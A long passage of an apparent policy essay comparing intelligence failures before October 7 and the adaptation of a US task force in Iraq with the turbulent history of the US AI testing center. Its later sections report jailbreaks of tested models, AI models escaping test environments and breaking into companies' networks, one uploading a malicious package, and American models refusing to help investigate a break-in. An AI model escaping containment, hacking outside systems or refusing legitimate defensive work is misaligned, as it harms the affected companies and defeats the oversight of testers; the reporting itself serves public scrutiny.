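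After an election in October changed the balance in the Knesset, its members voted 65 to 50 on November 25, in a preliminary reading, for a state commission of five members, which would have to publish an interim report within a year. The bill needs three more readings, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026). On December 4, Netanyahu offered for the first time to accept a state inquiry, as part of a deal on a unity government and only if both sides agreed on the judge who would lead the inquiry (i24NEWS's *Eisenkot aims to form government next week as Netanyahu offers state inquiry* (2026)). Two days later, Gadi Eisenkot, whose party had proposed the bill, told Israel's president that he had formed a government, which still needed the Knesset's approval. Israel still has no state inquiry more than three years after October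 7, whereas the Agranat Commission reported within six months of the 1973 war.

### Why it happened again

The chief of the devil's advocate unit warned about Hamas in September 2023. He wrote to senior officials on the 21st and 26th, spoke at an intelligence meeting on the 26th, and made his case in person to the head of Aman on the 27th, ten days before the attack. They were not persuaded. One explanation for the failure is that the unit had become too weak. By then, it consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, far too few to check assessments of all the threats Israel faced. But Hanauer and Connell doubt that a bigger staff would have made much difference.

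A second explanation is that Israel's leaders worried more about Iran, Hezbollah in Lebanon and violence in the West Bank. Even in Gaza, the army prepared for the previous war, concentrating on tunnels after 2014 and on rockets after 2021. These choices were not foolish, and Roll notes how successful Israeli operations have been since late 2023. They explain why Israel had so little intelligence coverage of Hamas's ground forces and so few soldiers on the border, but not why officers dismissed a detailed plan and reports of people rehearsing it. The priorities also resulted partly from the concept, since Israel seemed to have little reason to spend much on watching an enemy it believed wanted quiet.

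The third explanation is that nearly everyone in charge believed the same thing. An army official quoted in JNS's *There was no focal point on Oct. 7* attributed the mistaken view to "the Israeli establishment, both political and military." Michael Milshtein, a former head of Aman's department for Palestinian affairs, says politicians of all parties, the army and Shin Bet shared it.

Shin Bet's record is the best evidence that separate agencies can make the same mistake. The Agranat Commission had hoped that a second agency would see what Aman, the military intelligence agency, missed. Shin Bet is outside the army and had known of Hamas's attack plan for years, but it looked at much the same evidence as Aman and came to the same conclusion. A second agency is useful only if it thinks differently from the first, and agencies that serve the same government and read the same reports may not.

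It is harder to say whether the politicians led the officers or followed them. Ynet reports that Netanyahu heard only an outline of the plan in 2018. Army officers and Netanyahu both have an interest in spreading the blame. The records of the cabinet and the prime minister's office could help settle this, and a state commission would have the power to demand them.

The last possible explanation is Richard Betts's view that no reform can prevent every surprise. Hamas hid its intentions well by telling few people about the plan and sending orders by courier, and a rehearsal for war looks much like an ordinary exercise. Hamas came close to attacking twice in the two years before October 7, and Israeli intelligence did not notice at the time. But the warning was unusually specific. Israel had the plan, could watch Hamas rehearse, and had a source who named a date that was wrong by only about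 a week. Either surprise is inevitable even with such evidence, or officials judged the evidence badly. The Turgeman panel's conclusions favor the second explanation.

Israel could probably have avoided a disaster on this scale even if surprise was unavoidable. Commanders could have put a few more companies on the border over a holiday without changing any of their beliefs about Hamas. Wohlstetter had drawn much the same lesson from Pearl Harbor.

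The shared belief therefore seems to explain the most, with the shift of attention making it worse. The weakness of the dissent unit mattered less than either.

### What the case shows about formal dissent units

Devil's advocate units had a good reputation before 2023. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber security* says Israel's unit was influential in several instances. American intelligence agencies tried to create a similar program after the 1973 war, an effort Marchio's *Analytical Tradecraft* (2023) calls largely unknown.

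The Israeli unit formally lasted fifty years, longer than many reforms, but it weakened in practice. No law or commission had protected its staff, and in a quiet year it must have been hard to show why the unit was needed. An agency can keep claiming that it has a check on its assumptions long after that check has shrunk to almost nothing.

In September 2023, though, the unit did what its founders wanted when its chief challenged the mistaken assumption in time and in front of the right people. His role may have weakened his case, since colleagues can discount an official dissenter's argument more easily than the same argument from the head of research. He also gave only strategic warning, predicting a confrontation with Hamas but not an invasion on a particular day. One correct warning does not prove that the unit had good judgment, because people paid to argue the opposite will sometimes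 be right, and there is no public count of the unit's false alarms.

Formal dissent can also make a mistaken belief stronger. In the weeks before the attack, Israeli commanders set up "red teams," groups ordered to question the view that Hamas was deterred. At the end of September, the teams reported that Sinwar was acting pragmatically and did not want to escalate, which most of Aman already believed. Their further conclusions were due in November. Within a few days, commanders heard from one official dissenter that the concept was wrong and from several others that it was about right. They unsurprisingly preferred the second answer, and could now feel that they had tested it.

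Neither the unit nor the red teams could order anyone to act. A dissent unit might be more useful if its warnings automatically triggered a small precaution, such as extra guards over a holiday, so that it didn't first have to convince the people whose judgment it was questioning. The army would then sometimes reinforce the border when no attack was coming, just as it went on alert unnecessarily in the spring of 1973, and after enough false alarms commanders would probably want to abolish the rule.

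## A military task force that did adapt, Iraq 2003 to 2008

The CIA, the FBI and Israel's Aman all had units that kept information from each other, and each missed an attack. The US task force that fought al Qaeda in Iraq began with the same fault but overcame it, so it can be compared with those failures. Such successes are easy to overlook. The former CIA officer Bruce Riedel remarked that intelligence failures are much more public than successes in the Brookings Institution's *The Evolution of Joint Special Operations Command* (2013), the transcript of a public interview.

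Riedel interviewed General Stanley McChrystal, who led the US military's Joint Special Operations Command from October 2003 to June 2008. Its force in Iraq, Task Force 714, hunted al Qaeda in Iraq, which was led by the Jordanian Abu Musab al-Zarqawi. The task force started slowly, then changed almost everything about how it worked during the war. It is less clear how much safer this made Iraq.

### Bags of unread documents

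The task force came from units the United States had trained for hostage rescues and other rare, precise raids. *The Irreducible Minimum* (Shultz, 2018) describes them as secretive and highly compartmentalized, which did little harm while missions were infrequent. In Iraq they faced a large network whose mid-level organizers built bombs, moved money and found recruits, and killing one leader did not stop it.

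McChrystal told Riedel that when he arrived, his men were working from 14 or 15 places, each typically with about fifteen fighters, one intelligence specialist and a connection too slow for images or long documents. After a raid they put the phones, computers and papers in a sandbag or garbage bag, attached a note saying roughly that they had captured these things, and sent it to headquarters at Baghdad's airport. McChrystal recalled seeing the bags stacked in a room there. His staff got to them weeks later, if at all. Meanwhile the intelligence agencies, anxious to protect their sources, told the raiders just enough for a particular operation. This was structural secrecy much like that of the FBI's separate field offices.

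The task force fell behind at first. It did more of what it was already good at, while insurgents' attacks and other violent incidents rose from about 200 a week in early January 2004 to more than 600 by the end of April. According to Shultz, its leaders did not accept that the organization itself had to change until that fall, about a year after McChrystal took over.

### How the task force changed

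The new way of working was known as F3EA, for find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze. The task force identified a person, established where he was at a given moment, and captured or killed him. It then examined whatever it had seized and used the results to choose the next target. The task force had always been good at the first three steps. Liam Collins, a retired colonel writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, explains that the main effort shifted to the last two, and that the other changes served to speed them up.

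McChrystal required every forward team to join a daily video briefing on operations and intelligence, and gave them the equipment to do it. Other commands and Washington agencies joined later, and by 2007 thousands of people were taking part from as many as 72 places. A team in western Iraq could hear what another team had learned the night before without anyone having to decide that it needed to know.

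McChrystal also sent liaison officers to any organization whose help he wanted. Commands often use such jobs to get rid of people they can spare, but McChrystal's rule, given in *Team of Teams* (2015), was that if losing the person didn't hurt, the commander should pick someone else. He wanted senior people in return. *Secret Weapon* (Lamb and Munsing, 2011), written for the National Defense University, is the fullest independent study. Because of Pentagon security rules, it calls the commander "General Smith," but the description fits McChrystal. Smith complained that agencies would happily lend him young volunteers, who could not telephone their own director when they needed something. He eventually had a senior intelligence official as a deputy and an ambassador on his staff.

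Analysts from the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and elsewhere moved in with the raiders. Previously, one organization had found a target, another had raided it, and a third had perhaps looked at the papers, and the target had time to get away at each handover. Al-Mihdhar had disappeared in 2000 during a similar handover between two CIA offices. Now the raiders sketched where they had found each prisoner and each phone, so that interrogators knew which phone belonged to which prisoner. Specialists in Washington looked at captured files within hours over a satellite link. Smith told his officers to share first and to "share until it hurts," which one of them took to mean sharing so much that he worried about going to jail.

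Finally, McChrystal let lower-level teams make more decisions themselves. Jensen (2016), in *Innovation in Contact with the Enemy*, notes that the task force's teams, unlike regular units, could act on what they had just found in a raid without asking permission. In a 2013 interview with *Foreign Affairs*, excerpted on the blog Isegoria, McChrystal said a team could eventually go through the whole cycle three times in one night. The second and third targets would be people nobody had heard of earlier that evening.

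### From 18 raids to 300

McChrystal said in the same interview that the task force carried out 18 raids in August 2004, which it considered breakneck speed, and 300 in August 2006.

Shultz and Jensen both repeat these numbers, so they look better supported than they are. Shultz's note leads back to McChrystal's interview, and Jensen's version clearly resembles it. Other evidence suggests that the scale is right. Collins reports only ten operations against Zarqawi's network in April 2004. Lamb and Munsing cite the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who spoke in 2008 of 10 to 20 captures a night. His figure counts captures instead of raids, covers a different year, and again comes from a military source, but that many captures would be hard to make with 18 raids a month.

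Part of the increase came from added resources. In 2003 the task force had one Predator drone and one helicopter with a camera; it later had dozens of surveillance aircraft. Its interrogation staff grew from about a dozen to more than a hundred. "We were fat with resources," one team leader told Lamb and Munsing. Nobody has published how much of the seventeenfold rise came from these added resources, but the unread bags show that the old organization was wasting much of what it already had.

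### Whether the raids reduced violence

A raid is an output. The outcome that mattered was violence in Iraq, and the two did not move together, as Shultz's figures show.

| Period | Raids per month | Violent incidents per week |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | 18 | about 600 |
| August–September 2006 | 300 | more than 1,400 |
| Summer 2007 | about 300 | nearly 1,800 |
| End of 2009 | perhaps 60 to 90 | fewer than 200 |

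Violence more than doubled while the raids multiplied. It then fell steeply in 2007 and 2008, when the number of raids was roughly flat. An airstrike killed Zarqawi in June 2006, after more than 600 hours of aerial surveillance, but his death did not stop the civil war he had wanted. McChrystal conceded that Zarqawi had arguably already started it.

Steady losses may have taken time to wear the network down. McChrystal said his team commanders felt it "cracking" by the end of 2006, when the overall figures were still getting worse. But much else also changed in 2007. The United States sent about 30,000 more troops and adopted a strategy of protecting the population, and Sunni tribes turned against al Qaeda, a shift known as the Awakening. Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro, whom Shultz quotes, concluded in 2012 that without the Awakening, violence would still have been at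 its mid-2006 level when the extra troops left.

Lamb and Munsing give the most convincing account of what the raids contributed. They write that by the end of 2004 the teams were tactically impressive but made no strategic difference. When the teams broke up a cell, it would re-form, and the damage they did sometimes turned local people against the Americans. The teams counted raids but did not assess their effect. They became much more useful once they worked with the regular troops who held the same streets. In Ramadi in 2006, for example, the task force diverted an armed drone to help a tribe that al Qaeda was attacking, and the tribe changed sides. Lamb and Munsing call the teams a catalyst for the improvement but admit that they lack the data to weigh the teams against the other causes.

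The gains did not last either. Al Qaeda in Iraq recovered after US forces left in 2011, became the Islamic State, and took Mosul in 2014. Shultz blames the Iraqi government's sectarian policies and the lack of any American effort at political reconciliation. The task force's leaders had expected something like this, and told Shultz that raids could suppress such a group but could not settle the conflict that produced it.

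### Wrong houses and abused prisoners

At three hundred raids a month, the task force also made many mistakes. In 2011 Dana Priest and William Arkin reported in *The Washington Post* that the command picked the right home, business or person only about half the time, according to two senior commanders. The commanders thought this was a good rate. In the mistaken raids, armed men broke into people's homes at night, and sometimes people died.

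The speed also depended on interrogation, where the task force's early record was terrible. In 2006 *The New York Times* and Human Rights Watch published accounts by American personnel of beatings and other abuse at Camp Nama, the task force's detention site in Baghdad, some of it after McChrystal had taken command. The *Times* reported that the CIA had barred its staff from the site in August 2003. The abuse was wrong, and it also drove away an agency whose help the task force badly needed. McChrystal later built a new facility with more oversight. Collins describes this facility but doesn't mention the earlier abuse.

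Much of the praise for the task force comes from people who served in it. Shultz's article relies heavily on interviews with the task force's leaders, and *Military Innovation in War* (Shultz 2016) uses the same kind of evidence. A reviewer in The Intercept (2021), scathing about McChrystal's book *Risk*, asked why anyone should take advice from generals whose wars had gone so badly. That is a fair challenge to McChrystal's claims to have beaten al Qaeda in Iraq, but it has less force against the narrower claim that the unit learned to act on information within hours, which outside partners and regular army officers confirmed to Lamb and Munsing.

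### The conditions for the change

A single success can mislead as badly as a set of failures, because units that failed may have done the same things. Iraq offers some comparisons. In late 2004, another joint task force in Baghdad was assigned to find dangerous members of the former regime. It also brought together the FBI, military intelligence and other agencies, but that was evidently not enough, and the task force collapsed. Its leaders changed often, its members were unsure of its purpose, and it had little authority or money.

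In Mosul, a regular army brigade adapted in much the same way as McChrystal's task force. Its soldiers learned that they had to act within 45 minutes of a tip, and captains could move on to a new target without asking permission. Calls to its tip line rose from 40 a month to 400. Adapting therefore did not require an elite force, although several of the brigade's officers had a special operations background.

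Four conditions stand out from these cases:

- **Rapid feedback.** Raiders knew by morning whether the intelligence had been right. Analysts saw someone act on their work, which many had never experienced.
- **One commander for a long time.** McChrystal stayed for almost five years. His men served short tours but knew they would be back within months, so it was worth their while to fix things that took longer than a tour.
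- **Wartime money and authority.** McChrystal had ample funds and unusual freedom. He still could not give orders to the civilians on his teams, and one participant described the relationship as "ask, not task."
- **Tolerance of failure.** An empty house did not end a career, and officers from failed teams took what they had learned to new ones. McChrystal was less tolerant of people. He sent team leaders home early if they could not work with other agencies. The tolerance was also cheap for the Americans, because Iraqis bore much of the cost of a bad raid.

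### Posen's and Rosen's theories

Political scientists have two well-known explanations of how armed forces change. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen argued that they rarely change unless civilian leaders who fear defeat force them to. Those leaders usually have the help of a "maverick," an officer with unconventional ideas who knows how to carry them out. Posen's main example was Britain in the 1930s, where civilians pushed the air force to invest in fighter defenses although it preferred bombers.

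Stephen Rosen disagreed in *Winning the Next War* (1991). He thought mavericks usually lacked the influence to change much, and that peacetime innovation came from respected senior officers who opened new promotion paths for younger ones. The US Navy got its aircraft carriers partly because Admiral William Moffett made sure that flying could lead to high command. Change of this kind is slow because the younger officers need years to reach senior posts.

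The new methods came from McChrystal and his subordinates, while civilians mostly supplied money and permission. Jensen applies Posen's theory to the special forces in Iraq, and McChrystal looks a little like the maverick in that theory. But according to Shultz, Washington often dismissed early signs of an organized insurgency, so it could not force anyone to adapt to one.

Rosen's account of peacetime fits the speed of the change poorly, because two years is too short for a new career path to produce generals. It better fits what came afterward, when McChrystal's deputy William McRaven succeeded him and Austin Miller, who had outlined the F3EA cycle as a colonel, later led the command too. In Rosen's separate account of wartime, armies go wrong by measuring the wrong thing and improve when they find a better measure. McChrystal told Shultz that his force had to stop asking whether it was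 catching people and start asking whether it was winning. The force seems to have understood this before it managed to act on it, since Lamb and Munsing found the teams still counting raids at the end of 2004.

### What a peacetime testing body could copy

A body that tests AI models could adopt several of these practices without much difficulty. It could seat its weapons and hacking specialists beside the people who run the tests, lend its best staff to other agencies, and let a tester who notices something odd follow it up that day without asking permission. A legislature could give the body's head a long fixed term. A briefing open to thousands would be more difficult, because companies give the body trade secrets along with their models.

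Rapid feedback is harder to arrange in AI testing. If testers report that a model could help someone make a weapon, years may pass without an attack, and nobody will know whether the testers were wrong or the warning worked. Testers could record predictions about what a model can do and compare them with what users discover in the weeks after release. They would get better at judging the model's abilities but would learn little about harm. They would also need to avoid the task force's early habit of counting raids. The US center's count of more than 40 completed evaluations likewise measures output and doesn't show whether anyone is safer.

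A peacetime body cannot reproduce the urgency of war. Jensen finds that the American military changed because it was failing, and that warnings before the invasion had not been enough. A testing body has to adapt in response to such warnings alone. The urgency also faded as Iraq grew calmer in 2008. Agencies began to withdraw people from the joint teams or send less experienced ones, and McChrystal's departure that June disrupted relationships he had built himself.

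He had considered putting the arrangements in writing but decided against it because he thought the agencies would commit to less than they were already doing. He was probably right, but the decision left his successors with little to hold the agencies to. Testing bodies that depend on the goodwill of AI companies face the same choice with less shared interest. The CIA and the task force wanted to defeat the same enemy, whereas a company about to release a model may prefer that the testers find nothing.

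## The US center for testing AI models

The US government's center for testing AI models has had three names in three years. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In 2026 it also lost two directors, stopped publishing most of its findings and came under White House supervision. Zegart's model explains why agencies change too little, but this center has changed a great deal and may still be falling behind.

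### A small office in the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department announced the institute under President Joe Biden and placed it in NIST, which develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate. NIST had already done similar work. Since 2017 it has tested facial recognition software that developers submit voluntarily and ranked it by accuracy, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025).

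In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. That November, the institute published an evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers compared the model with its predecessor and two OpenAI models and found it had become more capable in biology, hacking and software development. They also got past its safeguards with publicly known "jailbreaks," requests worded so that a model answers when it should refuse. In December, the institute published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1, thirteen days after the model's full release.

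The institute also set up a task force on national security testing with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The task force was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

But no law established the institute. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, tried to pass one in 2024 and promised in February 2025 to try again. In the meantime, the institute depended on the Commerce Department. It survived when President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on the first day of his second term, and Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, reestablished it under its second name. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the change moved the institute's emphasis from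 safety toward standards and innovation.

The center kept testing models and gained a new task that suited the new administration. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate." The center published critical evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026.

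Congress gives the center $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) counts about $15 million for the year by including half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Either amount is very little for studying an industry this large.

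### Two directors in four months

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. At first, the company gave it only to selected firms, including Amazon and Microsoft, for defensive work, the Miami Herald reported. The White House's cyber office held two meetings with industry in late April about the dangers of such models. Officials also discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

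That same month, Collin Burns became the center's director, but he held the job for only four days. Burns was a respected AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the White House removed him partly because of its hostility to the company. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose."

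Chris Fall took over the center. On May 5 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put fast innovation first. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the description of the agreements from its website without explanation.

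On July 20 the department confirmed that Fall was leaving after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the center's acting director, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. It is unclear whether Fall left by choice. Ro Khanna (2026), the top Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, told Lutnick in a letter that Fall had resigned, but also cited press reports that the White House had ousted him. In November the center still had no permanent director.

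### The June executive order

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a new way of testing AI models for one danger, their ability to hack. It works in four steps:

1. The Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified set of tests. They had 60 days to do so, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.
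2. The agencies set a threshold on those tests, and the NSA's director decides which models cross it. These become "covered frontier models."
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government such a model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they can strengthen their defenses early.

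According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. The Commerce Department, which houses the center, would therefore be consulted in the new process but would not run it, although the center had been doing this sort of testing for nearly two years.

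The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA's director both help set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers check the work, because they do not depend on AI companies for money.

CISA, one of the three agencies, was also poorly equipped to take on new work. Its staff had fallen from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, MeriTalk reported. According to the Brennan Center, the administration had forced out nearly all of its senior career officials.

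### The halt to public reports

A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing reports on the models it tested while they put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. The center could still test models and share its results inside the government. The instruction came as officials grew more worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story.

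The instruction itself is not public, and the best primary documents are two letters from members of Congress. On June 26, Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible." In August, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the halt. Both letters rely on the *Journal*'s report, so they show that members of Congress took the halt seriously but do not independently confirm it.

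Two publications involving the center still appeared during the halt, though neither was the center's own report on an American model. In July the center and the British institute published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. In October Scale, a company that builds tests for AI, published a chemistry test it had developed with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The test has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale ran it on about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous.

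The center also reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though Trump's own plan had given it that job. Fear of helping attackers does not easily explain this.

Some results should be kept secret, because a detailed account of how to get a model's help with a weapon would be dangerous in itself. But in its 2024 reports, the center compared models in broad terms and said that known jailbreaks worked, most of which attackers could find out for themselves. Withholding only the methods would have removed most of the danger. By withholding the conclusions too, the government made it harder for outside researchers to notice the center's mistakes.

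### The export controls on Anthropic

The June order did not allow anyone to block a model, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, an existing power over sensitive technology, to much the same effect. As Senator Schiff (2026) and four other senators described in a letter to the administration, the department told Anthropic on June 12 to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both models down worldwide within hours. The department cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow jailbreak. It lifted the last of the restrictions on June 30.

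Transformer reports that the center's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, even though the dispute was about how dangerous a model was and the center's own department made the decision. The center seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, and someone briefed Fall on the model's technical capabilities. But the outcome reportedly depended on a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

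The government shut down two of the world's most advanced models in an afternoon, which also suggests that its main problem was not slowness or lack of power. The senators objected that nobody outside the government could tell what standard it had applied or predict when it would act again.

### AI agents that broke into other companies

In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped their testing environment during one of its evaluations and broken into the network of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody had instructed them to. According to the senators' letter, Hugging Face had to investigate the break-in with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help with much of the work.

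Anthropic then disclosed, between July 30 and September 9, four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions but judged the behavior misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

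Other developers had similar trouble. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed a similar case in September, according to *The Indian Express*'s *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Khanna's letter says that Kimi K3 got out of a test environment and onto the open internet in August.

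For people worried about AI, these incidents were somewhat like the 1998 embassy bombings, though far less harmful, because a predicted danger had now occurred. The incidents also showed that the June order left a gap. Under the order, the government would get a model shortly before its developer released it to partners, which is too late to prevent a break-in during the developer's own tests.

### The tests of August

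On August 3, a White House official said the voluntary hacking tests were final. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) says the government invited Anthropic to a meeting about them the next day, and reportedly OpenAI and Google too. Trump had ordered the tests two months before the announcement, although it looked like a response to the break-ins. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the agencies met their deadline. The FBI failed to do the same with its case files.

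*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration did not publish the framework, the measures it would use, or the date companies would start using it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the cyber office declined to hand over key documents around the end of October, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

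Members of Congress mostly responded by asking questions. Dozens of them wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on August 10, and both replied without giving all the information requested, according to Representative Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the pending FRONTIER Act and pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September.

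### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing." In early November, the Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would check whether they complied. On December 3, the White House announced the first deadlines, saying that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

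The accord addresses the right stage, because a company's safety team can monitor a model long before government testers receive it. But it is a promise by the companies to supervise themselves, made two months after several of them had failed to contain their models.

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order telling federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", without changing the legal definition, as Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Within two weeks, the center had its third name.

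On October 4, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). Trump put Clayton in charge of coordinating federal efforts to keep the US ahead in AI, and separately asked a council of science advisers for a report on the risks. Clayton had run the intelligence office only since August and was still trying to undo its staff cuts.

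### What closer ties to the White House could mean

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. By November, officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press.

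Critics worry that people close to the president could soften or bury the center's findings to please the industry. Politicians can also press an inspector who reports to them to find a disfavored company's models dangerous. This is a real concern with Anthropic, since the White House apparently removed a director partly because he had once worked at the company.

Others think the center could gain prominence, and perhaps money. The export controls in June partly support this view, because the center had tested the model but its results hardly mattered to the people making the decision. Michael Hayden thought a Director of National Intelligence needed to be close to the president to succeed, and the same may be true of a small testing office with no legal powers.

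Events have already partly tested the optimistic argument. Lutnick invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the center around April, about six months before the October report. In those months the White House removed one director, a second left, and Cairncross helped to stop the public reports. The center's regular budget stayed at $10 million. Congress controls appropriations, which are slow, so the lack of new money proves little so far. But closer supervision has taken away some of the center's independence and brought it little in return.

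The center could still gain influence without losing all its independence if it reported to the White House and also published its main conclusions. Officials would then hear its results in time, and outsiders could notice if the published conclusions looked odd. Currently, the center reports to the White House but does not publish its main conclusions.

### The three tests of adaptation

Zegart's first test is whether senior officials recognized the threat. They clearly recognized the threat of hacking. On May 13, Representative Latta (2026) and other lawmakers warned Cairncross that AI could find and exploit software flaws on a scale "existing public and private processes are not equipped to handle." Three weeks later, Trump signed an order that treated AI partly as a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).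 It is less certain that officials had recognized before July the danger of models escaping during tests, and the June order did not directly address it.

Officials also met the second test, because they saw that the government had to change. They would hardly have created a new testing process, a task force and a new chain of command if they had thought the old arrangements were good enough. They disagreed about which agency should do the work. Some told the *Journal* that the June order gave a new group the job the center was already doing.

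The third test is how far they achieved the changes they wanted, and the record is mixed. They got a set of hacking tests in 60 days and an accord within about two months of the first break-ins, which is fast for any government. But adaptation also requires the result to fit the outside world better, and secrecy makes that hard to judge. Outsiders can't tell how good the hacking tests are, and some of the developers may not find out much either, because the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with them.

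The center's own results are not encouraging. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the center. The center may have reported some privately, and it has less than a third of the British institute's staff. Still, if its work were improving the models, these documents are one place where signs of that should appear.

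### Inertia or instability

Little of this looks like the liability of time. The center is three years old and has some of the best AI specialists in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who previously led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Its testing staff seem to have kept working through every change of name and director. The presidents Zegart describes neglected their intelligence agencies because they had better uses for their time, whereas Trump's White House has repeatedly intervened at the center.

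Rivalry among agencies fits much better. The *Journal* described the June order as a win for Bessent and Cairncross, and by October the Treasury, the NSA, CISA, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and Clayton's task force all had some part in overseeing AI. Structural secrecy could follow, because the NSA has the classified tests, the center has the long experience with the companies, and they will need to share what they know. A task force already connects them, so this is a risk more than a known failure.

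Congress also behaves much as Zegart would predict. Members of both parties have praised the center or asked why it has no director, but bills to establish it in law were still pending in July. That month, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said interest in strengthening it might suddenly grow once "some scary thing happens." By the end of July, AI models had broken into several companies. The government then created an accord and a task force, while the center's annual appropriation remained $10 million.

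Some of the upheaval may be useful. If hacking is now the most urgent danger, it makes sense to involve the NSA, which knows more about it than NIST does. Budd, who wanted the center to keep publishing, also welcomed the NSA's role. A government adapts when it moves work to the agency best able to do it, even if the agency that loses the work suffers.

But handing over one task did not let the center concentrate on the rest. It still had to test models for biological and chemical dangers and assess Chinese systems while its leaders kept leaving. The joint task force that collapsed in Baghdad in 2004 had much the same problems. McChrystal's force changed even more than the center has, but it did so under one commander, who quickly learned what worked.

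Instability therefore explains the center's troubles better than inertia. Because the center had no statute, officials could rename it, replace its director and stop its reports without asking Congress. A law would not have prevented all of this instability. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had one and still lost nearly half its staff in eighteen months.

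## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has no more legal protection than the US center, since ministers created it and could abolish it without asking Parliament. But its history has been much calmer. Prime ministers from both main parties have supported it, and it has become larger and better funded than the US center. Its worst trouble so far came in September 2026, when the White House asked American companies to hold back the models that the institute exists to test.

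### From taskforce to institute

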